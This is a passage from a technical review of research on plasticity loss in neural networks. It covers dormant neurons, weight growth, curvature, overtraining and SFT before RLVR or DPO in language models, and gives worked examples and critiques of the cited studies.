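In *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024) found a different kind of failure after a single change of data. They first trained four types of network, including a small transformer (the architecture behind most language models), on part of a dataset, sometimes with random labels mixed in, and then on the complete, correctly labelled set. The networks could still reach near-perfect training accuracy, but they generalised less well to unseen images, especially if the first set had been small or noisy.

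Lee and colleagues then tried several remedies in the hardest case, where the first phase used 10% of the data and half the labels were random. Four methods designed to preserve trainability made the training loss fall faster but did not improve accuracy on unseen images. L2 regularisation and data augmentation helped, and a version of shrink and perturb that moved the weights 80% of the way back to their initial values helped most.

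The two sets of results are compatible, because a network may lose trainability only after many changes of task but can generalise worse after one. Preference training with a few batches is closer to the second case. Its first batches may also be noisy, since Lambert expects early deliveries from data vendors to be of poor quality.

### Dormant neurons

In a network with ReLU activations, a unit whose input is always negative outputs zero whatever the network is shown. Normally it also passes back no gradient, so its incoming weights stop changing and it stays silent. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure how close a unit is to this state by comparing its activity with the average for its layer:

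s_i = E|h_i(x)| / [ (1/H) Σ_k E|h_k(x)| ]

- h_i(x) is the output of unit i for input x.
- E is the average over inputs.
- H is the number of units in the layer, and the sum runs over all of them.

A unit is τ-dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ. Suppose the four units of a small layer have average activities of 2.0, 1.0, 0.95 and 0.05. The layer average is 1.0, so with τ = 0.1 only the last unit is dormant. (The paper describes the scores in a layer as adding up to 1, but with this formula their average is 1.)

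Sokar and colleagues found that dormant neurons accumulated steadily in DQN, a standard agent for Atari games, and faster at higher replay ratios. They traced this mainly to moving targets. When they trained an image classifier with fixed labels, the number of dormant neurons fell, but it jumped each time they shuffled the labels. An agent learning from a fixed dataset still accumulated dormant neurons, but stopped when they fixed its targets too. DPO's labels do not change, so by this evidence DPO should create few dormant neurons.

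ReDo checks the network for dormant neurons at regular intervals and recycles them. For each one, it draws new incoming weights from the original random distribution and sets the outgoing weights to zero. The neuron responds to inputs again but doesn't affect the network's output until training changes its outgoing weights. ReDo prevented DQN's collapse at high replay ratios, and over 17 Atari games at a replay ratio of 1 it outperformed both resets and weight decay. Recycling random neurons or the most active ones instead caused performance to collapse.

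This suggests that dormant neurons cause some of the damage, though recycling also gives the network new random weights, which might help for other reasons. Sokar and colleagues also trained a DQN network with many dormant neurons to imitate a better agent. It did much worse than a new network, but the two networks differed in many other ways.

*Understanding plasticity in neural networks* tested this and similar explanations more strictly by training 128 DQN agents on small image tasks and regularly measuring each network's plasticity. If dead units caused the loss of plasticity, networks with more of them should have been less plastic in every setting. Instead, the direction of the relationship depended on how the task gave rewards. The relationship also changed direction between settings for the rank of the features, the rank of the weights and the size of the weights. None of these can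 be the single cause of plasticity loss, but they may still contribute to it. A factor that matters in one network may make no difference in another, or a different problem may hide its effect.

The same researchers traced one case of unit death to the Adam optimiser. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square, and the first average updates faster. While a network has its labels memorised, both averages are close to zero. If the labels then change, the gradient jumps and the numerator grows faster than the denominator. With Adam's usual decay rates (0.9 and 0.999), steps are about 6.5 times their normal size ten updates after the jump. In their experiment, these large steps killed most of the network's ReLU units. Making the denominator less sensitive to small gradients and letting its average update faster prevented the failure. In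 DPO with β at 0.01, a pair's weight in the gradient stays near one half for a long time, so a period of near-zero gradients before a jump is much less likely.

### Redundant features and uneven weights

Units can all be active and still carry little information if they respond to the same things. To detect this, Dohare and colleagues put a layer's outputs in a matrix, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and compute its singular values, which measure how much the outputs vary in each independent direction. Their "stable rank" is the smallest number of singular values, starting from the largest, that together make up more than 99% of the total. If a layer's four singular values are 10, 5, 3 and 2, its stable rank is 4. If they are 19.9, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, its stable rank is 1, because the outputs of the four units vary almost entirely in one direction.

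In Dohare and colleagues' experiments, this rank and the number of active units both fell as accuracy declined. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, gives each unit a utility, which is a running average of its activity multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. At long intervals, the method reinitialises the unit with the lowest utility, then protects the new unit from replacement for a while so that it has time to become useful. In the last layer of the ResNet, which has 512 units, it replaced about one unit every 200 updates. The method kept the rank high and eliminated the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100. Because it also keeps units from becoming inactive and introduces small new weights, its success does not show that the fall in rank caused the loss.

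*SingularClip* (Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand, 2026) looks at the singular values of the weight matrices, which determine how strongly a layer stretches signals in each direction. As a network trains, a few directions come to dominate, and the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values grows. Gradients travel back through the same matrices. If a layer has singular values of 3 and 0.01, a gradient in the weak direction reaches the earlier layers at 1/300 of the strength of an equal one in the strong direction. This does little harm while the task stays the same, because it uses the strong directions, but a new task may need the weak ones.

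To test this, they built untrained networks in which some singular values were equal and the rest were close to zero, and scaled the weights to the same overall size in every network. The fewer large singular values a network had, the longer it took to learn a set of handwritten digits. Because the networks were untrained, no other effect of earlier training could have slowed them down. Trained networks with more uneven weights at the start of a task had lower accuracy during it, but this evidence is a correlation. Their theorem for a simplified two-layer network gives a lower bound on learning time that grows only with the logarithm of the unevenness, so the guaranteed slowdown is modest.

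Kastner and colleagues clip every singular value to a range from 1/c to c. With c = 2, no layer can more than double or halve a signal in any direction. On five sequences of image tasks, clipping beat resets, shrink and perturb, and several other methods. They measured only training accuracy on these tasks, so the result concerns trainability. With simulated robots, clipping beat resets at every replay ratio, but at one update per step, an agent with layer normalisation and neither clipping nor resets did better than both.

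### The shape of the loss surface

The curvature of the loss surface limits how fast training can reduce the loss. If the loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, plain gradient descent with a learning rate above 0.02 diverges in the steep direction. At a learning rate of 0.01, one step removes the error in the steep direction, but halving the error in the flat direction takes almost 7,000 steps. A network can learn more slowly because its steepest directions become steeper, its other directions flatten, or both.

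*Understanding plasticity in neural networks* presents evidence that steepness, also called sharpness, increases during training. In one comparison, two copies of a network took steps of equal length, one following the gradient and the other moving at random. The steepest directions became steeper much faster in the copy that followed the gradient, and its updates for different inputs began to interfere with each other. So moving away from the initial weights does not alone explain the harm. When trained on new targets, networks taken from later in training improved more slowly but did not level off early, which suggests that they were learning slowly rather than getting stuck.

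Layer normalisation, which tends to smooth the loss surface, was among the best remedies tested and sometimes preserved plasticity better than resetting the last layer. It also improved an agent's performance across 57 Atari games, although better plasticity may not be the reason.

Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, instead attribute the loss of plasticity to the flattening. On three sets of images, networks lost directions of curvature as they lost plasticity, and the same regularisers preserved both. They report that each earlier explanation failed in some setting. Given the numbers above, both accounts could be true of the same network.

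Loss of trainability almost means having a loss surface that is hard to descend, so measuring curvature is close to measuring the problem itself. This may be why curvature tracks plasticity better than the number of dead units does. It also makes curvature a less satisfying explanation, because something must still have changed the surface.

### Weights that grow

Weights tend to grow during training. This can make the gradients unstable in a network without normalisation, and it slows learning in a network with it. *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains why learning slows in normalised networks.

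Take a layer whose output is normalised straight afterwards. If all its weights double, its signals double, but the normalisation divides the increase out again. The output f depends on the direction of the weight vector θ and not on its length:

f(cθ) = f(θ), and therefore ∇f(cθ) = (1/c) ∇f(θ), for any c > 0

Suppose the weight vector has length 10, the gradient has length 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. Changing only the vector's length does not affect the output, so the gradient is at right angles to the vector. A step of length 0.1 therefore turns the vector by about 0.1/10, or 0.01 radians. If the vector's length doubles to 20, the gradient halves to 0.5, the step shrinks to 0.05, and the vector turns by about 0.05/20, or 0.0025 radians, a quarter of the original angle. Adam largely cancels changes in the size of the gradient, so its step stays at about 0.1 and the vector turns by about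 0.005 radians, half the original angle.

When rescaling a layer's weights doesn't change its output, its effective learning rate depends on the size of those weights. With learning rate η and weights θ, the effective rate is η/‖θ‖² for plain gradient steps and η/‖θ‖ for steps of fixed length, which is the case closest to Adam. Each step is at right angles to the weights, so it also increases their norm slightly. Unless something shrinks the weights, the layer therefore learns more slowly as training continues.

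Lyle and colleagues tested this by training a network to memorise random labels for CIFAR-10 images, then drawing new labels and continuing the training, 500 times in all. The weights grew, the gradients shrank and performance on later tasks fell. When they rescaled the weights to their original length after every task, the network kept performing like a new one. Rescaling doesn't change the output of such a network, so it restores the speed of learning without removing anything learned. No other proposed cause has been tested as cleanly. Their full method, Normalize-and-Project, adds normalisation before each nonlinearity and rescales the weights regularly during training.

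This could also explain why Dohare and colleagues found that normalisation made plasticity loss worse, although other researchers recommend it. Normalisation keeps signals in a healthy range, and with Adam it can revive dead units by letting a small gradient reach them. But unless something controls the size of the weights, it also lets the effective learning rate decline.

Lyle and colleagues found that agents learning a single task can depend on the decline in step size, because parts of the value function require small steps, and that weight decay can hurt these agents by keeping the steps too large. Dohare and colleagues also found that L2 regularisation had mixed effects. It kept networks improving over 5,000 image tasks. On a simulated ant task, it reduced the collapse of PPO but made the weights so small that the agent could not commit to good behaviour.

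Weight growth should matter little in a short preference run. At a learning rate of one millionth, for example, Adam moves a weight by only about 0.0002 over 188 updates. If a language model has lost plasticity through weight growth, most of that growth probably happened in pretraining.

### Features that barely move

A network can fit new data almost without changing its features. Theorists call this the lazy regime. If the weights stay close to their starting point θ₀, the output is approximately a linear function of the change in the weights:

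f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

When the weights stay close to their starting values θ₀, the gradients at θ₀ act as a fixed set of features, and training only changes how the network combines them. When the weights move further, the features themselves change, which is called feature learning. Researchers can tell the two apart by measuring how much the network's activations on the same inputs change between the start and end of training.

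Lazy training is harmless if the starting features suit the new data, as a pretrained model's may. It becomes a problem if early training has left features that fit only the early data. The network may then fit later examples by recombining these features, but do badly on unseen ones. This would explain why Lee and colleagues observed a loss of generalisation without a loss of trainability. They found no consistent relationship between accuracy on unseen images and the size of the weights, the share of active units or the rank of the features.

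The evidence that lazy training causes the harm is indirect. Ash and Adams' warm-started networks generalised best when they ended far from their starting weights, as expected if they had to replace their early features. But those networks also differed in learning rate and batch size. Weight growth might contribute too, since a layer whose weights hardly change direction cannot change its features much.

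Even in the lazy regime, training can fail if the features are not distinct enough. The neural tangent kernel measures how distinct they are. For two inputs, it is the dot product of their gradients, ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′), which gives how much a small update on one changes the output for the other. If two inputs have identical gradients, every small update changes both outputs equally, and the network cannot learn to raise one and lower the other. The rank of the full matrix of these products is the number of independent changes the network can make.

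Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity* that falling rank in this kernel is one of two causes of plasticity loss in agents. In a large enough network, random weights give the kernel full rank with probability 1. A network that starts each round of learning with the weights from the previous round has no such guarantee, so the rank can fall, though the argument doesn't show that it does.

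### Causes still in dispute

Several recent explanations involve a collapse in the singular values or eigenvalues of a matrix, but they differ on which matrix. Kastner and colleagues point to the weights, and Wu and colleagues to the neural tangent kernel. According to Kastner and colleagues, a 2025 paper by He and colleagues identifies a collapse in the Hessian, the matrix that describes curvature, when one task gives way to the next. The three collapses may be the same event measured in different places, because the kernel consists of gradients that have passed through the weight matrices, and curvature depends on those gradients too. Kastner and colleagues came closest to isolating one of the three by making the weights of untrained networks uneven, but this probably changes the other two as well.

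Researchers also disagree about the role of old data. The other cause Wu and colleagues propose is that new data produce too small a gradient. If an agent has fitted its first 999 episodes perfectly and adds one more to its buffer, the old episodes contribute no gradient. The new one makes up a thousandth of the data, so the average gradient is a thousandth of what the new episode would produce by itself. With k episodes in the buffer, the factor is 1/k. The derivation assumes that the network fits its buffer completely each time, and it ignores the effect of moving targets.

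Wu and colleagues' remedy, Sample Weight Decay, draws recent transitions more often. A transition's weight starts at 1 and falls linearly with age until it reaches a minimum. They report that this improved several agents on Atari games and control tasks. But the method also corrects a separate problem, which is that uniform sampling from a growing buffer draws early transitions too often, so the gains do not confirm that weak gradients were the cause.

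Ash and Adams also observed that data a network has already fitted produce almost no gradient, but they drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They thought the new data had too much influence, so they shrank the weights to make the old data count again. The difference is partly due to different goals. An image classifier has to do well on both old and new images, whereas an agent's early transitions come from a policy it has since improved on. Preference data could resemble either case. Pairs that compare a model's early, clumsy responses may deserve less weight as the model improves, but a pair that teaches it to divide twelve pens into groups of three remains just as useful throughout training.

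## How early training stages affect later learning in language models

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from agents and image classifiers that started from random weights. A language model reaches preference training after pretraining and SFT, and either stage could already have made it harder to train. Researchers have tested this mostly since 2025, one stage at a time and with different measures. Some measure how quickly a model learns something new, while others measure its score after the next stage or how far that stage moves its weights or answers. A model can do badly on one measure and well on another.

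### Learning a new language after long pretraining

For *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge trained eight small transformers on a repeating sequence of eight languages. The models trained on 5 billion tokens of each language before moving to the next, so a full cycle took 40 billion tokens, and training continued for up to 48 cycles. The models had between 5 million and 314 million parameters, not counting the embedding table that turns tokens into vectors.

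At the end of each cycle they copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, and then discarded it. Vietnamese never appeared in the main sequence. They added up the copy's validation loss over the whole Vietnamese run, which gives the area under the loss curve (AUC). A model that learns more slowly has a larger AUC. They compared the value after cycle k with the value after the first cycle:

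change (%) = 100 × (AUC_k / AUC_1 − 1)

The optimiser was also restarted at the beginning of every task, so outdated running averages cannot explain a slower start, and the cause must be in the weights.

At first, most of the models learned Vietnamese faster as they saw more of the other languages. Eventually the trend reversed in all of them. The two smallest began to get worse straight after the first cycle, and the 83-million-parameter model only after the seventh. The changes were small: at its best, the largest model's AUC was just over 1.5% below its starting value. Differences between the languages were large enough to hide the effect, because a model that had just trained on English learned Vietnamese better than one that had just trained on Japanese. To locate the turning point, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues therefore used only probes taken after Russian, Chinese and German, which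 help with Vietnamese to a similar degree. They then fitted a power law:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269

- T is the number of 5-billion-token tasks before learning starts to get worse.
- P is the number of parameters, again without the embedding table.

Because the exponent is below 1, doubling a model's size delays the onset by a factor of only about 1.77. The formula predicts onset at 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a 1-billion-parameter model and at about 9 trillion tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model. The second figure is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the study was 22 times smaller. Two of the eight models also fit the curve poorly.

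The onset is also only the point where a model stops getting better at learning Vietnamese. The formula puts that point at about 90 billion tokens for the 27-million-parameter model, but the model trained on 320 billion tokens before it learned Vietnamese less efficiently than it had after its first cycle.

Ordinary pretraining mixes its data instead of switching abruptly from one language to another. When Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained their 5-, 12- and 27-million-parameter models on a constant mixture of the eight languages, all three still eventually lost plasticity. This result is more worrying for ordinary language models than the loss under abrupt switching, but it comes from the smallest models. The runs also kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, whereas developers usually lower it towards the end of pretraining. The size of the weights, the share of dormant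 units and the behaviour of the attention heads each failed to match the decline in at least one model, so the cause remains unknown.

### The order of the pretraining data

Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, use the term primacy bias more narrowly to mean lasting harm from the kind of data a model is trained on first. They train one model on the target data from the start and another on different data first, then put both through the same second phase of training. They measure the bias as the difference between the two models' final losses on the target data.

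Small image networks were trained first on real images with random labels, then on correctly labeled images. Narrow networks never fully recovered from the random labels, but sufficiently wide ones ended almost as accurate as if they had trained on correct labels throughout. The wide networks also tended to use different units for the random and correct labels, which suggests that they had spare capacity and did not need to repurpose the units shaped by the random labels.

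The language experiments used models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. In the first half of training, models trained on either English or one of four alternatives: code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, both groups received three English updates for every one from the alternative. At all three sizes, the models that began with an alternative ended with a higher loss on English than those that began with English.

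That result may simply reflect how much English each model saw. In the billion-parameter runs, the English-first model made 75,250 updates on English, while the other model made 32,250. Harwani and Zheng reply that each phase was largely long enough for the models to converge, but this is hard to accept given how little text they used. The largest model processed about 1.4 billion bytes in total, or 1.4 bytes per parameter. A common rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter, and a token usually covers several bytes. A fairer control would give both models the same amount of English and change only when they see it.

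The same problem affects their remedy, Exposure Therapy, which replaces 30% of updates throughout training with examples from a small sample of the later data. It lowered the loss on English, and also the combined loss on English and the alternative. But it raised the share of English updates from about 38% to 56%, and a more even mixture should do better on a test that is half English.

Both studies tested models under conditions far from those of a deployed model. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, thousands of times as much text as Harwani and Zheng's largest model processed. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' power law would place the onset of plasticity loss for a model of that size at about 10 trillion tokens. If the law held that far beyond the sizes they tested, Llama-3-8B would already have been losing plasticity when its pretraining ended,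 but nobody has run the Vietnamese test on such a model.

### Overtraining before fine-tuning

The figure for Llama-3-8B comes from Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They used OLMo-1B, an open billion-parameter model whose developers published copies saved throughout pretraining. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned these copies to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each.

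Before fine-tuning, the copies improved steadily with more pretraining. After fine-tuning on the Anthropic-HH dataset, the copy that had seen 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following than the copy that had seen 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. Overall, the 3-trillion-token copy was no better than a copy with half as much pretraining.

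All these copies came from one run in which the learning rate was gradually falling, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of data. To isolate the effect of data, Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on different amounts of text, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added the same amount of random noise to each model's weights. The longer a model had pretrained, the more the noise raised its loss on ordinary web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also raised this loss more in models that had pretrained longer. Springer and colleagues call this pattern progressive sensitivity.

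They explain this with a simplified network of two linear layers, which learns the features of its data one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature lowers the loss, but it also gives noise one more thing to damage. When noise is added to the weights afterwards, learning feature n changes the loss by at least:

(2dγ² − σ_n) · σ_n

- σ_n is the strength of the feature.
- d is the width of the network.
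- γ is the size of the noise added to each weight.

With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, the term 2dγ² is 0.5. A feature of strength 2 lowers the noisy network's loss by up to 3, while a feature of strength 0.3 raises it by at least 0.06. Longer pretraining adds weaker and weaker features, and past some point each new one raises the noisy network's loss.

Unlike a network that has become too rigid to change, an overtrained model changes easily, and the changes destroy more of what it knew. Much of the harm is therefore forgetting, but some of it affects the new task. With the learning rate tuned for each model, longer pretraining eventually raised the loss on the fine-tuning task for two of six datasets, and the loss on web text for four. A smaller learning rate protects old knowledge, but the model then learns less of the new task.

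Springer and colleagues did not find the effect in 7-billion-parameter models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. This is only weak reassurance, because those models were trained on at most about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas OLMo-1B began to show the effect at about 2,500 and Llama-3-8B was trained on nearly 1,900. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out that their power law agrees with the results for both sizes. The agreement may be a coincidence, however, because they measured how fast models learn a new language, while Springer and colleagues measured benchmark scores after fine-tuning.

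If pretraining does reduce plasticity, its settings should matter as well as its length. According to Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger weight decay in pretraining can make a model more plastic even though its pretraining loss is higher. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used a common decay value of 0.1 in their own models, and plasticity still declined. A developer who chooses between pretrained models by loss alone may therefore choose one that is harder to adapt.

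### Too much SFT before reinforcement learning

The closest language-model equivalent of the priming experiment comes one stage later, between SFT and reinforcement learning. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Runze Liu, Jiashun Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model EvoLM-4B on 100,000 mathematical examples. They saved one copy after 2 epochs and another after 32. They used a constant learning rate and no weight decay, so the copies differed only in length of training.

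| Before reinforcement learning | 2 epochs | 32 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.111 | 0.002 |
| Entropy of the next-token distribution | 0.184 | 0.024 |
| MATH-500 problems solved in one attempt (%) | 15.2 | 15.8 |
| Further problems solved with several attempts (points) | 15.3 | 11.2 |

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. After 32 epochs, the model had memorised its training data and nearly always put almost all the probability on one token. Its accuracy on a single attempt was slightly higher than before, so a developer checking only that score would have preferred it. But its attempts had become more alike, and extra attempts helped less.

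Both copies then went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check scores each answer as right or wrong. The algorithm, GRPO, sampled eight answers to each problem and compared each answer's reward with the group's average. It then made above-average answers more likely and the others less likely.

The heavily trained copy gained less from this. Its gradients were larger than the other copy's, but its weights moved less. This can happen because the training code limited the overall size of each gradient and Adam largely cancels any remaining difference in size, so how far the weights move depends mostly on whether successive gradients point the same way.

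Runze Liu and colleagues propose a repair called Rejuvenation, which they apply before reinforcement learning begins. The first step, fusion, moves every weight part of the way back to its value in the base model, which is the pretrained model before SFT:

θ_fused = α · θ_SFT + (1 − α) · θ_base

They set α to 0.5. If SFT raised a weight from 0.20 in the base model to 0.26, fusion lowers it to 0.23.

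The second step completely resets some neurons to their base-model weights. It runs the base model and the over-trained model on the same responses and finds the tokens where their entropies differ most. For each of these tokens, it estimates how much every neuron contributed to the over-trained model's score for that token, then resets the top 1% of neurons. These estimates are approximate, and exact formulas exist only for neurons that write directly to the model's main internal signal.

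The scores below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks and three benchmarks of other knowledge and reasoning. DFT is an alternative loss for SFT that gives less weight to improbable tokens to limit over-confidence.

| Starting point for reinforcement learning | Overall before | Overall after | Mathematics after | Other after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs of SFT | 9.1 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 14.1 |
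| 32 epochs of SFT | 10.0 | 14.9 | 17.5 | 12.2 |
| 32 epochs with the DFT loss | 8.5 | 15.2 | 18.3 | 12.1 |
| 32 epochs, then fusion only | not given | 17.0 | 19.3 | 14.8 |
| 32 epochs, then fusion and neuron resets | 5.4 | 17.5 | 19.7 | 15.3 |
| 2 epochs, then fusion and neuron resets | not given | 17.6 | 18.9 | 16.3 |

The model gains the most from reinforcement learning after rejuvenation, 12.1 points, but that figure overstates the benefit because rejuvenation first lowers the score from 10.0 to 5.4. Final scores are a better guide, and the rejuvenated model finished 2.6 points above the model that skipped rejuvenation and half a point above the one that stopped SFT after 2 epochs.

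Fusion alone accounts for 2.1 of those 2.6 points, and the evidence that the neuron resets add the other half point is weaker. Resetting 0.5% of neurons per token instead of 1% gave a final score of 16.7, and resetting 4% gave 15.6, both below fusion alone. The 1% rate seems to have been chosen using the same benchmarks, so that gain could be chance.

A second experiment used Qwen3-8B on τ-bench, where a model acts as a customer-service agent and has to use software tools. Runze Liu and colleagues trained the model on retail tasks and also tested it on airline tasks. The repair had mixed results, although they write that it brought the over-trained model up to or beyond the lightly trained one on both. On retail tasks, it raised the over-trained model's final score from 70.3 to 77.0, still short of the lightly trained model's 78.3. On airline tasks, the over-trained model had the best score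 of all, 19.9, and the repair lowered it to 17.5.

The mathematics results show that a model can look slightly better after more supervised fine-tuning and end up worse after reinforcement learning. Whether it lost plasticity depends on the definition. Runze Liu and colleagues define plasticity as the ability to improve through reinforcement learning, so a loss of plasticity could refer to two different problems. The weights may have become hard to change in a useful direction, or the model may produce such similar answers that it rarely finds a better one to learn from. Nikishin and colleagues separated these possibilities in agents by training a new network on a failed agent's data. A similar test here would train the over-trained model on answers written by the lightly trained one. If it learned well from them, the main problem would be the lack of variety in its own answers.

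In the last row of the table, rejuvenation also raised the overall score of the model trained with only 2 epochs of SFT, which had little damage to undo. The model's mathematics score fell, while its score on other subjects rose by 2.2 points. This pattern looks more like a recovery of knowledge that SFT had weakened than a restored ability to learn.

### Pretraining as the early experience

Nikishin and colleagues attributed primacy bias to an agent's first transitions. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extend the term to all of pretraining. They argue that a model relies on features it learned in pretraining, so reinforcement learning mainly improves what it could already do. They offer this as an answer to a dispute over whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on those it could already solve.

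The usual measure in that dispute is Pass@k, the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. If it succeeds on a single attempt with probability p, then:

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, a measure called Pass@128. If training lowers that 2% to zero while raising the success rate on another problem from 60% to 90%, the model's average accuracy improves but it can solve fewer problems, which researchers call a loss of coverage.

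Nguyen and colleagues first tested the idea on handwritten digits, where they could control the pretraining data. They made the frequency of the i-th most common digit proportional to i^(−β). At β = 1.2, the most common digit makes up about 41% of the images and the rarest less than 3%. After pretraining the network on these images, they trained it with GRPO on mostly common digits, mostly rare digits or an even mixture.

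The pretrained network lost coverage in all three cases, whereas a randomly initialised network did not. Training on rare digits raised coverage at first, but then the network began to forget the common ones. After more skewed pretraining, the network needed more updates to learn the rare digits, although it eventually classified all the training examples correctly. The comparison with a network that had no pretraining is good evidence that pretraining can slow later learning. It is much less clear that the result extends from ten digits to mathematical reasoning.

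One study tested whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) stays in the lazy regime, where features barely change. It took published language models and used a linear approximation to predict their output from the change in weights. The KL divergence between the predicted and real outputs, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained with reinforcement learning. For two models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it was 12.7 and 17.9.

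This shows that reinforcement learning changed the models very little, though they may have been able to change more. A linear approximation gets worse with distance from the starting point, so it should fail for any training that moves the weights far enough, as heavy SFT does. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the approximation began to fail when they trained their own model for longer. The lazy behaviour may have come from short training with a small learning rate rather than from a reduced ability of the weights to change.

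Their last experiments used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and a set of 7,500 mathematics problems. They sorted the problems by difficulty and trained separate copies for 512 steps on the hard ones, the easy ones or the full set. The table gives Pass@128 on three benchmarks:

| Training data | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| Full set | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
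| Easy problems | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard problems | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

Training on easy problems reduced coverage on every benchmark, while training on hard problems left it roughly unchanged. Accuracy on the hard problems barely rose during training. When Nguyen and colleagues continued training to 2,048 steps, overall coverage fell because the model forgot easier problems, but it also solved more of the problems that the original model had never solved. The trade-off partly carried over to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where training on hard problems preserved more coverage than training on the full set but still left it below the original model's on two of three benchmarks.

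Each configuration had only one training run, so differences of a point or so mean little. Slow progress on hard problems also has a more ordinary explanation, which is that GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all receive the same reward. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all 16 of its attempts will fail in about 85% of groups. Any model would progress slowly on such a problem, whatever its early training. The problems were also sorted by the model's accuracy after an earlier round of reinforcement learning, so the "hard" ones were those on which that training had achieved least.

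Even if the account is correct, it would not show that a model overfits its first batch of preference pairs, because the early experience in this account is pretraining, and all the preference data comes later. The remedy would also be different, since resetting a model to its initial policy keeps everything it learned in pretraining.

### Whether SFT fixes a model's values

Similarly, if SFT teaches a model to take a certain stance on immigration or abortion, preference training may no longer be able to change it. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters through both stages. At regular points in training, they asked 550 questions on 11 such topics, sampled five answers to each, and used GPT-4o to estimate whether each answer supported a position, opposed it or stayed neutral. They define a stance's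 drift as the change in its average probability over a training stage.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed the models' answers quickly, and the direction depended on the data. When the smallest Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, made its answers more supportive.

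Preference training on two popular datasets changed the models' stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues trained for three epochs each with PPO, DPO and SimPO, a method related to DPO that has no reference model. In their tabulated results for three topics, DPO never changed the probability of any stance by more than 0.13. SimPO raised the probability of a supportive stance on climate change by 0.27, so their description of the drift as minimal for all three methods is a little too strong.

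The preference data explain this better than a loss of plasticity after SFT does. Bhatia and colleagues found that the two responses in a pair usually took the same stance and differed in style or length, and a model cannot learn to oppose a policy from pairs in which neither response opposes it.

They therefore built a new dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one response supporting a position and one opposing it. When the supporting responses were marked as better, DPO made the model much more supportive on immigration (a reported drift of 0.53). When the labels were reversed, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. SimPO had a weaker effect than DPO, and PPO had almost none. The models could still change their answers, so the lack of contrast in the usual datasets explains much of the earlier result.

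PPO may also have failed to change them because its penalty holds the model close to the reference model, here the SFT model, rather than because the weights had become rigid. A weaker penalty allowed more drift. DPO compares the model with the same reference. In the reversed case, it also started from a model that rarely gave opposing answers, which may be why it moved only part of the way.

Bhatia and colleagues note that a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, reports a similar pattern for safety. A stage can have a large effect simply because it comes first and uses data with a clear direction, so neither pattern shows that SFT damages a model's ability to learn from preferences. A direct test would take copies of a model with different amounts of SFT and train them on the same high-contrast pairs, with the same penalty and number of updates. If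 the copies with more SFT learned the new stance more slowly even when they started from the same mix of answers, that would be evidence of lost plasticity.

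## What repeated training on the same preference data does

When DPO returns to a preference pair, the size of the update depends on how well the model already ranks that pair. The measure of this is the margin, m, which is β times the gap between the two log ratios in the DPO loss. The loss on the pair is −log σ(m), and differentiating it gives the gradient:

∇L = −β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)]

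The part in square brackets is the direction that makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor σ(−m) is the pair's weight:

| Margin m | Weight σ(−m) | Gap between the log ratios, β = 0.1 | Gap between the log ratios, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | −20 | −200 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 20 | 200 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 40 | 400 |

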